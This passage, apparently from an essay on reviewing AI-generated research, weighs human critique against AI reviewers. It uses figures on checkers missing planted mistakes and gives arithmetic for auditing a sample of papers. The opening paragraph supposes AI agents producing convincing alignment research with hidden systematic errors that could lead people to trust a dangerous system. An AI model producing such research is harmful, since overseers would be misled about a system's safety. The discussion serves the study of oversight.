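*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect human critique to become more valuable. It argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to supervise because they have no clear measure of success. AI agents could therefore produce convincing research with systematic errors, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. People might then trust a dangerous system because the research supporting it seemed sound.

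Adding more AI reviewers may not solve this. The GPT-5 checker missed 40% of the planted mistakes. Three checkers with that miss rate would together miss only 6.4% if their misses were independent, but still 40% if they all missed the same mistakes. The large overlap between AI reviewers suggests their misses are not independent, so a person who thinks differently could add much more than a fourth checker.

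This argument doesn't favour every kind of human critique. People and agents both miss the errors it describes, so an ordinary careful reading may not find them either. The human work that gains most may be designing tests that expose such errors, for instance by planting known mistakes in automated research and measuring how many the reviewers find.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects the opposite. Because AI produces text faster than people can read it, he thinks AI will eventually both write and review papers, and that researchers should plan for this now. He also points out that good prose is no longer a sign that an author put in months of work. Low prices and GPT-5.2's high ratings make it plausible that much routine human reviewing will become redundant, especially checking for wrong formulas and inconsistent tables.

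AI tools can write papers too quickly for people to review them all, but people could still audit a sample. If two referees spend 12 hours each on a paper, reviewing 1,000 papers takes 24,000 hours, while auditing 50 random papers that the AI reviewers have approved takes 1,200. If the audit finds no serious errors, the referees can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the approved papers contain a serious error they would have recognised. In the parts of alignment research that are hardest to supervise, however, referees may not recognise the errors that matter most, in which case a clean audit would be little evidence that those errors are absent.
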